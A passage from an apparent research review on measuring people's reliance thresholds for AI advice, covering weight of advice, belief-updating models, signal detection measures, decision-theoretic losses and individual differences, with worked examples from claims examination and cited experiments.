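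The model also assumes that people form their own answer first. An examiner who reads the recommendation before opening the claim may never form her own, and *α* then mixes her willingness to switch with her unwillingness to think about the claim. Still, the method is the obvious choice for a tool that shows its answer at once, provided the organisation will turn the AI off for some cases. The table of switching rates also gives a soft threshold for a given level of self-confidence, which is the AI's stated confidence at which *α* passes 50%.

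### Advice that moves an answer part of the way

A user whose answer is a number doesn't have to take the AI's answer or leave it. If an examiner thinks a fair payment is 1,000, the AI proposes 2,000 and she settles on 1,300, she has moved 30% of the way. Psychologists call this fraction the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer)/(advice − first answer).

An average weight of 0.3 can come from very different habits. One examiner might move 30% of the way toward the AI's figure on every claim, while another ignores the AI on seven claims out of ten and adopts its figure on the other three. The first examiner takes on only part of each AI error, but the second takes on the whole error whenever the AI is wrong on a claim where they adopt its figure.

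The activation-integration model separates these habits. In the activation stage a person decides whether to use the advice at all, and in the integration stage how far to change her answer. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) proposed the model in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* after asking crowdworkers to date paintings, recognise cities, spot sarcasm and guess incomes. Participants answered on a slider before and after seeing advice. Everyone saw the same advice, labelled as coming from an AI for half of them and from people for the other half. Anyone who moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width counted as activated.

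People changed their answer after AI-labelled advice in 34.0% of sarcasm judgements and in 47.5% to 54.5% of judgements on the other three tasks. Labelling advice as AI rather than human raised this rate by about six percentage points on those three tasks and lowered it by about six on sarcasm, the only task where participants expected people to do better than AI. When people did change their answer, the label made no significant difference to how far they moved.

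Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people's opinions of an adviser determine whether they use its advice (activation), but not how much they use it. The evidence is mixed. The link between prior opinion and activation disappeared when the researchers described the advice on paintings as 65% accurate instead of 80%, and its estimated direction reversed at 95%. The link also wasn't significant among 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion. However, dermatologists with more experience were less likely to be activated, while experience had no significant effect on how far they moved. This is a separate reason to model the two stages separately.

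The model is worth using when people answer on a scale both before and after the advice. Its cut-off for activation is partly an artifact of the slider, since someone who is already 97% sure cannot move 3.5% further in the same direction. Activation also doesn't imply that the user acts on the AI's output. For example, a dermatologist can become slightly more worried about a lesion and still decide against a biopsy.

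### Response times and the amount of evidence

Evidence-accumulation models describe what happens during the decision. In the best-known version, the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, here "accept" and "don't accept". The drift rate *v* is the speed and direction of the build-up. The distance *a* between the boundaries represents caution. The model also has a starting point, which can favour one boundary, and a term for the time spent perceiving and responding.

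If the evidence starts midway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, the chance of accepting is

1/(1 + exp(−*av*)).

This has the same form as the soft threshold, with *av* in place of *k*(*x* − *τ*). If the drift rate is proportional to *x* − *τ*, the reliance threshold is the belief at which the drift rate is zero, and a more cautious user has a steeper curve.

Telling caution (*a*) from drift (*v*) requires response times as well as choices. A user with *a* = 2 and *v* = 0.6 accepts 77% of the time, and so does a less cautious user with *a* = 1 and *v* = 1.2. But their average decision times, given by (*a*/2*v*) tanh(*av*/2), are about 0.9 and 0.22 seconds respectively.

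Work in this tradition often calls the boundary the threshold, but it is an amount of evidence, so it differs from a reliance threshold. Raising it moves both boundaries outwards, which makes a user slower to accept and slower to refuse, but no stricter towards the AI. A user who accepts easily has a starting point close to the "accept" boundary or a drift rate that favours the AI.

*A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) applied the model to 102 Colombian students, who imagined needing guidance in 30 situations and chose between an AI and a person. Evidence drifted towards the AI for factual questions (average −1.26) and towards the person for social ones (0.70). The starting point was almost neutral at 0.52, and the researchers attribute the students' preferences mainly to drift, not to initial bias or caution. However, the students never saw an AI's answer, so they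 had nothing to accept or check, and the AI was always on the left of the screen. The study is a useful demonstration of the method, but it doesn't show that drift explains reliance on actual advice.

These models are a good choice for quick, accurately timed judgements with many trials per person, but a poor one for the claims examiner, who spends most of the ten minutes with a file checking.

### How advice changes the belief

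A threshold on belief takes *x* as given, but the AI's answer helps to form it. The user has a view of her own, sees what the AI recommends, and may revise her view before she acts. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this revision in detail. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", in this case an AI whose workings people don't know.)

Kovach and colleagues showed 160 photographs of faces to each of 377 participants living in the United States. For each face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation that read either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then change their answer. A bonus rewarded accurate probabilities. Removing 68 rounds in which people ran out of time left 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice. Counting a belief above 50% as a judgement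 of "over 21", people were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time.

People left their belief unchanged in 78.6% of cases. Their response depended on whether the AI agreed with them. When they were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their belief changed by less than one percentage point on average. When they put the probability at 10% or less and the AI recommended "over 21", their average belief rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. People whose initial beliefs were closer to the middle moved only about eight points when the AI contradicted them.

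Kovach and colleagues then estimated non-updating thresholds, the initial beliefs beyond which a recommendation no longer changed people's beliefs on average. After an "over 21" recommendation, average beliefs stopped changing once the initial belief that the person was over 21 was above 0.620. After an "under 21" recommendation, they stopped changing once it was below 0.310, meaning that people were already more than 69% sure the person was under 21.

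A non-updating threshold marks where advice stops changing a person's belief, but whether she acts on the advice depends on her reliance threshold. Suppose she is 70% sure that a face is over 21 and sees that the AI agrees. Her confidence is above 0.620, so if she behaves like the average participant, the advice leaves it at 70%. Because the AI gave the same answer, she is also 70% sure that its recommendation is right, so *x* = 0.7. To decide whether to let the person into a bar, she still has to compare *x* with her reliance threshold. With *k* = 12, she acts on the recommendation 77% of the time if that threshold is 0.6 and 23% of the time if it is 0.8.

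The average also hides large differences between people. Only 46.7% of participants individually showed threshold updating, with a detectable stopping point for both recommendations. Nearly all passed the study's three other tests, which checked whether people moved towards the advice, kept their beliefs in the same order, and moved further when the advice contradicted them more. But those tests detect only clear violations, so someone who never changed an answer would pass all three. Thirty-two participants never changed an answer, and another 302 did so less than half the time.

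Non-updating thresholds are not a good measure of trust either. After an "over 21" recommendation, participants who thought the AI was more accurate stopped moving at 0.57, while those who thought it less accurate stopped at 0.71. If a wider range of movement were a sign of trust, the first figure would be the higher one. Opinions of the AI were related to how far people moved when they did move. In a model that estimated a stopping point and a weight for each person, those who rated the AI's accuracy ten percentage points higher gave its advice about 0.034 more weight, compared with an average weight of 0.343. Those with more confidence in their own judgement gave it less. Neither the accuracy rating nor self-confidence was clearly related to the stopping point.

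### Too little weight, or a different rule

Economists usually describe belief revision with a version of Bayes' rule. The AI recommended "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so that recommendation should multiply the user's odds that someone is over 21 by 2.75, provided the AI's errors are independent of the user's. A user who starts out 70% confident should then rise to about 87%. A quasi-Bayesian model also multiplies the initial odds by this factor, but first raises each to a power that represents how much weight the user gives it. A power below 1 on the factor means that the user gives the advice too little weight.

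In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) used this approach to explain why AI predictions did not improve the average performance of professional radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although a radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray will often notice the same things, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI help.

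People also gave the AI too little weight in the age judgements. Fitting the quasi-Bayesian model to them, Kovach and colleagues estimated a power of 0.51 for the advice and 0.78 for people's own initial beliefs. But the model mispredicts how people revise their beliefs. For someone who starts at 2.5% and sees an "over 21" recommendation, it predicts a belief of about 10%, far below the observed average of 31.8%. A rule they call weighted inertial updating comes much closer, at 29%. Under this rule, a user keeps a belief that already agrees with the recommendation and otherwise moves it part of the way towards 50%. On data held back from the fitting, the rule had a lower average squared error than the quasi-Bayesian model (0.0336 against 0.0402), with one parameter instead of three.

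The AI showed the radiologists probabilities but showed the participants judging ages only a verdict, and people may combine a probability with their own view in a more Bayesian way. Kovach and colleagues reanalyzed the radiologists' data and found signs of the same pattern, with larger revisions when a confident AI contradicted a firm opinion. They call this evidence suggestive, so it is too early to say that one rule covers both kinds of advice.

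The rules' predictions of what people do differ most when the AI agrees with a user who is only fairly sure. If her belief starts at 2.5%, she is unlikely to act whether the advice raises it to 10% or 32%. If it starts at 70%, it stays there under the inertial rule but rises to about 79% under the fitted quasi-Bayesian model. With a threshold of 0.8 and *k* = 12, she would then act on the recommendation 23% of the time under the inertial rule and about 47% of the time under the quasi-Bayesian model.

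Choosing one rule for everyone may also be a mistake. When Kovach and colleagues allowed for two types of people, they estimated that 32.5% were quasi-Bayesian and 67.5% followed an inertial rule with personal stopping points. *Mix and Match* similarly models people who decide with AI help as a mixture of types, each with its own way of deciding, and infers the types from limited data.

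## Measuring a user's threshold

An ordinary log of accepted and rejected recommendations is rarely enough to estimate a reliance threshold. Suppose two claims examiners each accept 80% of an AI's recommendations. The first may think the AI is nearly always right and have a strict threshold, while the second thinks it is mediocre and has a lax one. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask how reliable they think the AI is, or vary its reliability and see when they stop accepting its recommendations.

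The usual method comes from research on human advice, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question, receives advice and answers again. Adapted for reliance thresholds, it runs as follows:

1. The user looks at a case, gives her own answer and states her self-confidence as a percentage.
2. She sees the AI's output and states how likely she thinks it is to be right.
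3. She accepts the output, checks it at some cost, or keeps her own answer.
4. The researcher repeats this over many cases while varying the AI's reliability, and includes plenty of wrong outputs and plenty of disagreements.
5. The researcher fits a threshold for each user, borrowing information from the other users where her own data are thin.

Published experiments usually use a simpler version. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, picked out the features it highlighted, made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. Picking out the features was an attention check, so the researchers knew that participants who kept their own answers had at least read the advice.

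A reliance threshold is a probability. A seven-point scale can show that people felt surer of one decision than another, but not whether a 6 means 80% or 95%. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* used scales from 0 to 100 and had people separately rate their confidence in their own choice and in the AI's recommendation. People rated the AI after their final choice, when they may adjust the number to fit that choice. Asking before the choice avoids this, but makes people think about the AI's reliability more than they normally would.

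Experiments of this kind usually give the user no way to check the AI's output. Her final answer then shows whether she prefers the AI's answer to her own, but not whether she would have checked the AI's answer first if she could. An experimenter can fix this by adding a button that shows more evidence but makes the user wait or give up part of her bonus.

### What recording a first answer changes

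The user's first answer shows whether she later changed her mind. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that it matters ethically whether the AI led someone to abandon a right answer or she would have been wrong anyway.

But people may treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may anchor on their first guess, and that in many real jobs they don't make a separate decision before the AI does. According to *Decoding AI’s Nudge* (2024), making people decide first can reduce over-reliance but may increase under-reliance.

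*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defends the two-step design by arguing that people who see the advice alongside the question have less reason to engage with the task, which can make over-reliance artificially high. This is a good argument for studies of students who try a problem before asking a chatbot, but a poor one for studies of an examiner who sees the recommendation as soon as she opens the claim, because her lack of engagement is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

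Answering first also means the user has already done the work, so accepting the AI's answer no longer saves effort. For the examiner who is right 90% of the time, this raises how likely the AI must be to be right, before accepting its answer is better than keeping her own, from 85% to 90%. If users respond to effort in this way, thresholds measured in a two-step experiment will be too high for a workplace where people see the AI's answer first.

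When there are no first answers, a separate group working on the same cases without the AI can provide the comparison. Berger and colleagues did this for some of the datasets in their pool. Their calculation gives a switching rate for each case rather than each person, so it can't measure individual thresholds.

For a tool that normally shows its answer at once, a reasonable compromise is to record users' own answers before showing the output in most cases, and to show it immediately in a random subset. The difference in how often users end up with the AI's answer shows the effect of having them answer first.

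### Cases, feedback and payment

Cases where the user and the AI disagree and the AI is wrong are scarce. Suppose an examiner and an AI each decide whether to pay or refuse claims. If the examiner is right on 80% of claims, the AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 26 claims in every hundred, and the AI is wrong on only 8 of those. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had fewer than eight disagreements per participant, which is enough to look for a tendency across the group but not to estimate individual thresholds.

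Researchers can deliberately include extra AI errors. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time. For each person, they chose 16 reviews, half of which the AI had gotten wrong. Participants' own first answers were right only about 55% of the time. If that held for the reviews the AI got wrong, each person still had only four or five chances to defend a right answer against wrong advice, so a single case could change their score by more than 20 percentage points.

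If a researcher adds errors and a user notices that the AI is wrong half the time, she will trust it less, so her acceptance rate in the experiment won't match her rate at work. Her threshold may still apply at work if the researcher measured her beliefs during the experiment.

Telling users after each case whether the AI was right brings their beliefs about its accuracy closer to the truth. But it also keeps changing those beliefs, so the researcher has to match each choice to the belief the user held at the time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* gave no feedback, to resemble jobs where people learn the outcome late or never. Schemmer and colleagues compromised by giving feedback on two practice reviews and none on the other 16.

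Participants' behaviour can change during a session even when they get no feedback. In the abstention study, participants who considered themselves experts became less willing to accept advice as the session went on, although all of it was appropriate. A researcher who always presents the most reliable AI first could mistake such a decline for a response to reliability, so the AIs should be presented in random order.

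How participants are paid determines how much a mistake costs them. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a base of €5.83. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* offered one bonus for the answer given before the advice and another for the answer given after it. Without the first bonus, participants could type anything and wait for the AI, so their first answers would be a poor guide to what they could do alone. If people were paid only for the errors they catch, they could earn the full bonus by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends scoring both the errors people correct and the true statements they wrongly change.

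Whatever the scheme, a threshold measured when a mistake costs 12 cents may be a poor guide to how someone handles an insurance claim.

### What the common measures miss

Suppose an examiner decides 100 claims, each either to pay or to refuse, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Her first answer is right on 70 and the AI is right on 80. They are both right on 60 and both wrong on 10, so they disagree on the other 30. The AI is right in 20 of these disagreements, and she switches to its answer in 8 of them. It is wrong in the other 10, and she switches in 3. The common measures describe her like this:

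| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's: 81 of 100 | 81% |
| Switch rate | Answers she changed: 11 of 100 | 11% |
| Switch rate when they disagree | Answers she changed: 11 of 30 | 37% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong answers she dropped for right advice: 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers she kept against wrong advice: 7 of 10 | 70% |
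| Final accuracy | Right final answers: 75 of 100 | 75% |

The agreement rate overstates her reliance on the AI, because 70 of her 81 matching answers were ones she had already given. The overall switch rate can understate it, because she can switch only when she disagrees. An expert who initially agrees with the AI on 95 of 100 claims can't have a switch rate above 5%, even if she switches every time they disagree. Calculating the switch rate only for disagreements fixes this, but it still doesn't show whether switching improved her answers.

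Final accuracy reflects whether switching answers helped, but Schoeffer and colleagues show that it can also rise just because people accept more of the AI's answers. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and a user accepts half its answers at random and reverses the rest. She is right 50% of the time. If she accepts 80% at random instead, she is right 62% of the time, though she is no better at spotting errors.

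*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar when it measured the share of cases where people accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted all its advice unread would have scored 75%. Adding explanations raised the share by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the explanations did not help them find errors. The study also found no statistical sign that explanations affected acceptance differently for right and wrong advice.

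Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both leave out cases where the user's first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whose answer she is relying on. The measures are more informative together. In the hotel experiment, people without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But these people switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, and their relative AI reliance was 30%, meaning they switched to right advice about as often. They hardly distinguished between the two and mostly kept their first answers.

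Explanations raised relative AI reliance to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell only to 69%. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people were therefore not just accepting more advice, right or wrong. The rates suggest that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, since the gap between how often they switched to each grew from about 1.5 percentage points to 8. But each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so this change could easily be chance.

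If a user's threshold falls and nothing else changes, her relative AI reliance should rise and her relative self-reliance should fall. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern with explanations that included examples. Relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher than with feature-based explanations, and relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than with no explanation. These intervals are too wide to rule out that discrimination also changed.

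The usual measure for numerical answers is the weight of advice, which averaged 0.51 in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology. The researchers had to drop cases where the first answer already equaled the advice, because calculating the measure would have meant dividing by zero. The weight of advice therefore also misses agreement and any increase in confidence that the agreement produces.

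Questionnaires cannot replace any of these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of how much they relied on the AI accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

Raees and Papangelis found little agreement among researchers about which measures to use. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 16 reported final accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance, 8 under-reliance, 8 agreement rates and 8 switch rates. The same behaviour can also have contradictory names. When someone replaces their own wrong answer with the AI's right one, some researchers call it "appropriate reliance", others "correct AI reliance", and others "beneficial over-reliance". Researchers can also use the same name for measures they calculate differently. The examiner's over-reliance, for example, is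 65% by the broad definition (13 of the AI's 20 errors) but 30% by the narrow one (3 of 10). A reader comparing two studies therefore has to check how each one calculated its figures.

### A signal detection example

Signal detection theory turns a user's rejection rates into one number for her discrimination and another for her willingness to accept. Treat "the AI is wrong" as the signal and "reject" as the response. The hit rate *H* is then the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right outputs she rejects. The function *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0. Discrimination (*d*′) and the criterion (*c*) are:

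*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Two users each judge the same 90 outputs:

| User | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 of 40 | 10 of 50 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| B | 18 of 40 | 3 of 50 | 1.43 | 0.84 |

User A rejects 70% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones. Since *z*(0.7) is 0.524 and *z*(0.2) is −0.842, her *d*′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or 1.37, and her *c* is half of 0.842 − 0.524, or 0.16. The same steps give B's numbers. The two discriminate about equally well, but B accepts 77% of all the outputs, compared with 58% for A. Someone who looked only at the errors each user caught would conclude that A is much better at spotting them.

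The sign of *c* depends on the scoring, so it is easy to misread. With the scoring used for users A and B, a high *c* means that the user needs strong evidence of a problem before rejecting an output. Among users with the same opinion of the AI, a higher *c* therefore means a lower reliance threshold. Berger and colleagues treat right advice as the signal and accepting it as the response, so a high *c* in their work means a reluctance to accept. Their pooled acceptance rates, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice, give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. If their data were scored the same way as for users A and B, *d*′ would be the same but *c* would be about −0.63.

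Even 90 outputs leave a lot of uncertainty. The difference in *c* between A and B is 0.68, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.1, so B almost certainly has the higher criterion. But the true difference in *d*′ could be as much as 0.9 in either direction. A researcher needs far more cases to show that two users discriminate equally well than to show that their criteria differ.

The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because *z* is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a case to the count of rejections and one case to the total. A user who rejects none of 50 right outputs then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5/51, or about 1%.

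### Which failure costs more

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separately calculate how much a user loses through poor discrimination and how much she loses by accepting the AI's answers too often or too rarely. Neither *d*′ nor *c* measures these losses. They define a user's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she takes the AI's answer. They compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same cases and both answers, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff.

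Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 familiar questions and a 20% chance on each of 40 unusual ones. The ideal decision-maker would accept the AI's answer on every familiar question, reject it on every unusual one, and get 86 right on average. The user accepts the AI's answer 50 times, on 40 familiar questions and 10 unusual ones, and would get 64 right on average.

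Guo and colleagues split this shortfall of 22 right answers into two parts by asking how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she, like the user, could accept only 50 times. She would use all 50 on familiar questions and expect 78 right answers. So the user loses 8 answers by accepting too rarely (reliance loss) and 14 by accepting on the wrong questions (discrimination loss). To make experiments comparable, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that choosing case by case could add. Always following the AI would give 62 right answers here, so choosing case by case could add at most 24, and the losses are 33% and 58%.

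Guo and colleagues call a user over-reliant only if her reliance level is above the ideal level. By that definition, this user under-relies on the AI, even though she accepts about 12 wrong answers.

Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and suggested that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. A later reanalysis found that people did accept the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, so general warnings to trust the AI less would have helped little.

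The method can also show that an experiment had little to measure. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from having the participants' answers as well as the AI's.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw it straight away. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups, but the reanalysis found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is further evidence that asking people to answer first can change the behaviour the researcher is trying to measure.

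The ideal decision-maker is hard to calculate when every case is different. The main versions of these reanalyses treat the observed outcomes as if they were known in advance, so they count unforeseeable errors as failures of discrimination. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases to limit this problem. The method also assumes that the final decision is either the user's answer or the AI's, which rules out numerical answers in between.

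### Why acceptance alone cannot identify a threshold

Turning a criterion into a reliance threshold requires knowing how often the user expects the AI to be wrong.

In the signal detection model, the evidence at a user's cut-off is exp(*c* × *d*′) times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. That comes to 1.24 for user A and 3.32 for user B. Multiplying this number by the odds of an error that the user expects before looking at the output gives the odds at which she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If A expects 10% of outputs to be wrong, the odds are 1 to 9 beforehand and about 0.14 to 1 at her cut-off. This means that she accepts outputs she thinks are at least 88% likely to be right. Other expectations give different thresholds:

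| Share of outputs the user expects to be wrong | A's threshold | B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (the true share in the test) | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.85 |

If both users expect the same share of errors, B always has the lower threshold. But suppose A has worked out that 44% of the outputs are wrong, while B still expects only 5%. A's threshold is then 0.50 and B's is 0.85, so B accepts more readily despite having the stricter threshold. Observing more acceptances and rejections under the same conditions, however many, would not show which of these explanations is true.

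Showing B the AI's error rate will do more to change what he does if he overestimates the AI than if his threshold is low.

The most direct solution is to ask users for their beliefs, so the procedure asks for a probability with every output. The other solution is to vary the AI's reliability. A researcher might give a user advice from several AI systems, truthfully labelled as 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% accurate. If the user nearly always accepts the advice labelled 90% or 95%, accepts half of the advice labelled 80% and rarely accepts the rest, her threshold appears to be about 0.8. But if she believes each system is ten points less accurate than its label, her threshold is really about 0.7. Using both methods lets the researcher check whether the user's beliefs match the labels.

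The questions should also have more than two possible answers, since disagreements on yes-or-no questions can't show whether a user compares her belief with a fixed threshold or with her self-confidence.

### Fitting thresholds for individual users

Once each choice is paired with the user's stated belief, logistic regression can estimate her soft threshold. If her log-odds of accepting are −9 + 12*x*, where *x* is her belief that the output is right, she accepts half the time when *x* is 9/12, so her threshold is 0.75. The coefficient 12 is her sharpness, *k*. If *k* is close to zero, her choices barely depend on her stated beliefs, and the threshold estimate is meaningless. Careless or rounded belief ratings also lower *k*, so a low value does not prove that she decides erratically.

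Fitting each user separately works badly when each has made only a few dozen decisions, and the threshold of a user who accepted everything can't be estimated. Fitting one curve to all users gives a stable estimate but hides the differences between them. The usual compromise is partial pooling, which moves each user's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when that user's data are less informative.

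In the simplest version, a user's own estimate gets the weight

*w* = *S*²/(*S*² + *E*²),

and the group average gets the rest. *S* is the standard deviation of thresholds between users, and *E* is the standard error of the user's own estimate. Suppose the group average is 0.75, *S* is 0.10, and a user's own data suggest a threshold of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.10. Her weight is 0.5, so the pooled estimate is 0.85. Four times as many cases would halve the standard error and raise her weight to 0.8, and an unchanged estimate of 0.95 would then become 0.91.

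Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas used partial pooling in their response-time model to get more precise estimates for individual students. They could also use the same model to test whether characteristics of the students or the questions predicted those estimates, which is better than fitting each person separately first and then treating the results as exact.

Partial pooling can mislead when a user is unusual. If her threshold is 0.95 and she has judged only ten outputs, the model will place her closer to the group average than she is. This is acceptable in a study of the whole group, but a manager who wants to identify the least cautious examiner needs more data on each person. The simple version also assumes that users cluster around one average. If half of them have thresholds near 0.6 and the rest near 0.9, it will pull the estimates for both groups towards 0.75, which fits neither.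 A model with several types of user, like the one in *Mix and Match*, works better in that case.

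## Estimating how much users differ

An insurer planning for a department of examiners needs to know how widely their reliance thresholds vary, and whether it can predict those thresholds before anyone uses the system. Few studies estimate thresholds directly. Most record how often people ask for an AI's output or follow it, which also depends on their beliefs about the AI, their self-confidence and how well they can tell correct output from incorrect output.

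### How wide the spread is

Some of the observed variation between users is chance. Suppose thirty examiners each have a 50% chance of accepting any recommendation, and each decides 20 claims. Their acceptance rates will still have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so one examiner at 30% and another at 70% would be normal. Chance also adds to the spread of estimated thresholds. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.14 and each has a standard error of 0.10, the true standard deviation is √(0.14² − 0.10²), or about 0.10.

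In one experiment, people differed in how often they asked for advice from generative AI by more than chance would explain. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip. For each event, participants could click a button to see a plan from ChatGPT, and they did so 81% of the time. In total, 126 participants asked for all four plans and 16 asked for none.

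If everyone had asked with 81% probability on each event, about 86 people would have asked on all four, and probably everyone would have asked at least once. So some people were more willing to ask than others. The beta-binomial, a simple model that gives each person their own asking rate, roughly fits the observed figures if the rates vary widely, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

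But people can ask for advice and still check it before acting on it. Most people who asked used the AI's plan heavily. On a 0-to-1 measure of textual similarity to ChatGPT's version, 53% of their plans scored above 0.8, compared with 5% of the plans by people who hadn't asked. The researchers had also secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. Only 15% of the plans by people who asked included that step, compared with 30% of the others. The people who asked may have been worse planners to begin with, but few of them seem to have checked the AI's plan well enough to notice the missing step.

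Reliance also varies among experts. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams, who picked AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Across 1,440 of these decisions, players adopted an AI's answer at rates ranging from 28% to 86%. That range is weak evidence about thresholds, because the question subjects and AI teammates also changed from round to round.

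### Self-confidence and confidence in the AI

Before each event, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in planning it themselves and how confident they were in the AI. Both answers strongly predicted who asked for help. By the study's estimates, someone who would otherwise ask half the time would ask 84% of the time if her confidence in the AI were one standard deviation higher, and 16% of the time if her self-confidence were one standard deviation higher instead. The two effects are almost equal and opposite, as a model based on trust minus self-confidence would predict.

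Much of the spread in asking may therefore come from beliefs and self-confidence, not from thresholds.

The same two ratings were much worse at predicting how much people used the AI's plan once they had asked for it. A difference of one standard deviation in either rating corresponded to a difference of only 0.02 or 0.03 on the similarity scale. One reason may be that people with little confidence in the AI had mostly not asked, so those who did ask were more alike.

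Confidence is also partly a result of using the AI. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. To predict reliance from confidence, researchers therefore have to measure confidence before people see the AI's output.

### Knowledge, experience and need for cognition

Psychologists call a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking "need for cognition". Several earlier studies found that people who score high on it accept fewer wrong AI recommendations, which would make it useful to measure in advance.

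Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, tested this and other predictors with 50 computing students. The students first rated their need for cognition, programming knowledge and confidence in their programming ability. They then solved 14 Python problems with a chatbot that gave sound recommendations on eight and deliberately flawed ones on six. The table gives the correlations between the ratings and what the students did. "Right choices" are sound recommendations accepted and flawed ones rejected.

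| Rating before the task | Right choices | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.37 | −0.31 | not significant |
| Programming knowledge | 0.37 | −0.44 | not significant |
| Programming self-confidence | 0.33 | −0.31 | not significant |

Nothing the researchers measured before the task, including general trust in AI and knowledge of AI, predicted over-reliance. But the study could easily have missed a modest correlation, because with only 50 students a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, and six flawed recommendations measure each student's over-reliance only roughly. Trust in the chatbot after the task did correlate with over-reliance, at 0.44, though the students' experience during the task may have caused both.

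Lower thresholds alone probably don't explain why the more knowledgeable students made more right choices, because lower thresholds would also have led them to accept more of the flawed recommendations. These students were probably also better at telling good recommendations from flawed ones, since someone who knows Python can see that a suggested loop will work.

This may also explain why self-confidence appears to have opposite effects in the two experiments. Confident event planners asked for less help, while confident programmers rejected less of the good help they got. Self-confidence makes users rate their own answers more highly relative to the AI's, but when it reflects real skill, it also comes with an ability to recognise good advice. A correlation between self-confidence and reliance therefore reflects both.

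Experts seem to rely less on AI. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' study, more experienced dermatologists were less likely to change their answers after advice. In the trivia tournaments, strong teams tended to under-rely on the AI and weak teams to over-rely on it. Teams in the middle had the best balance, and a team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used the AI.

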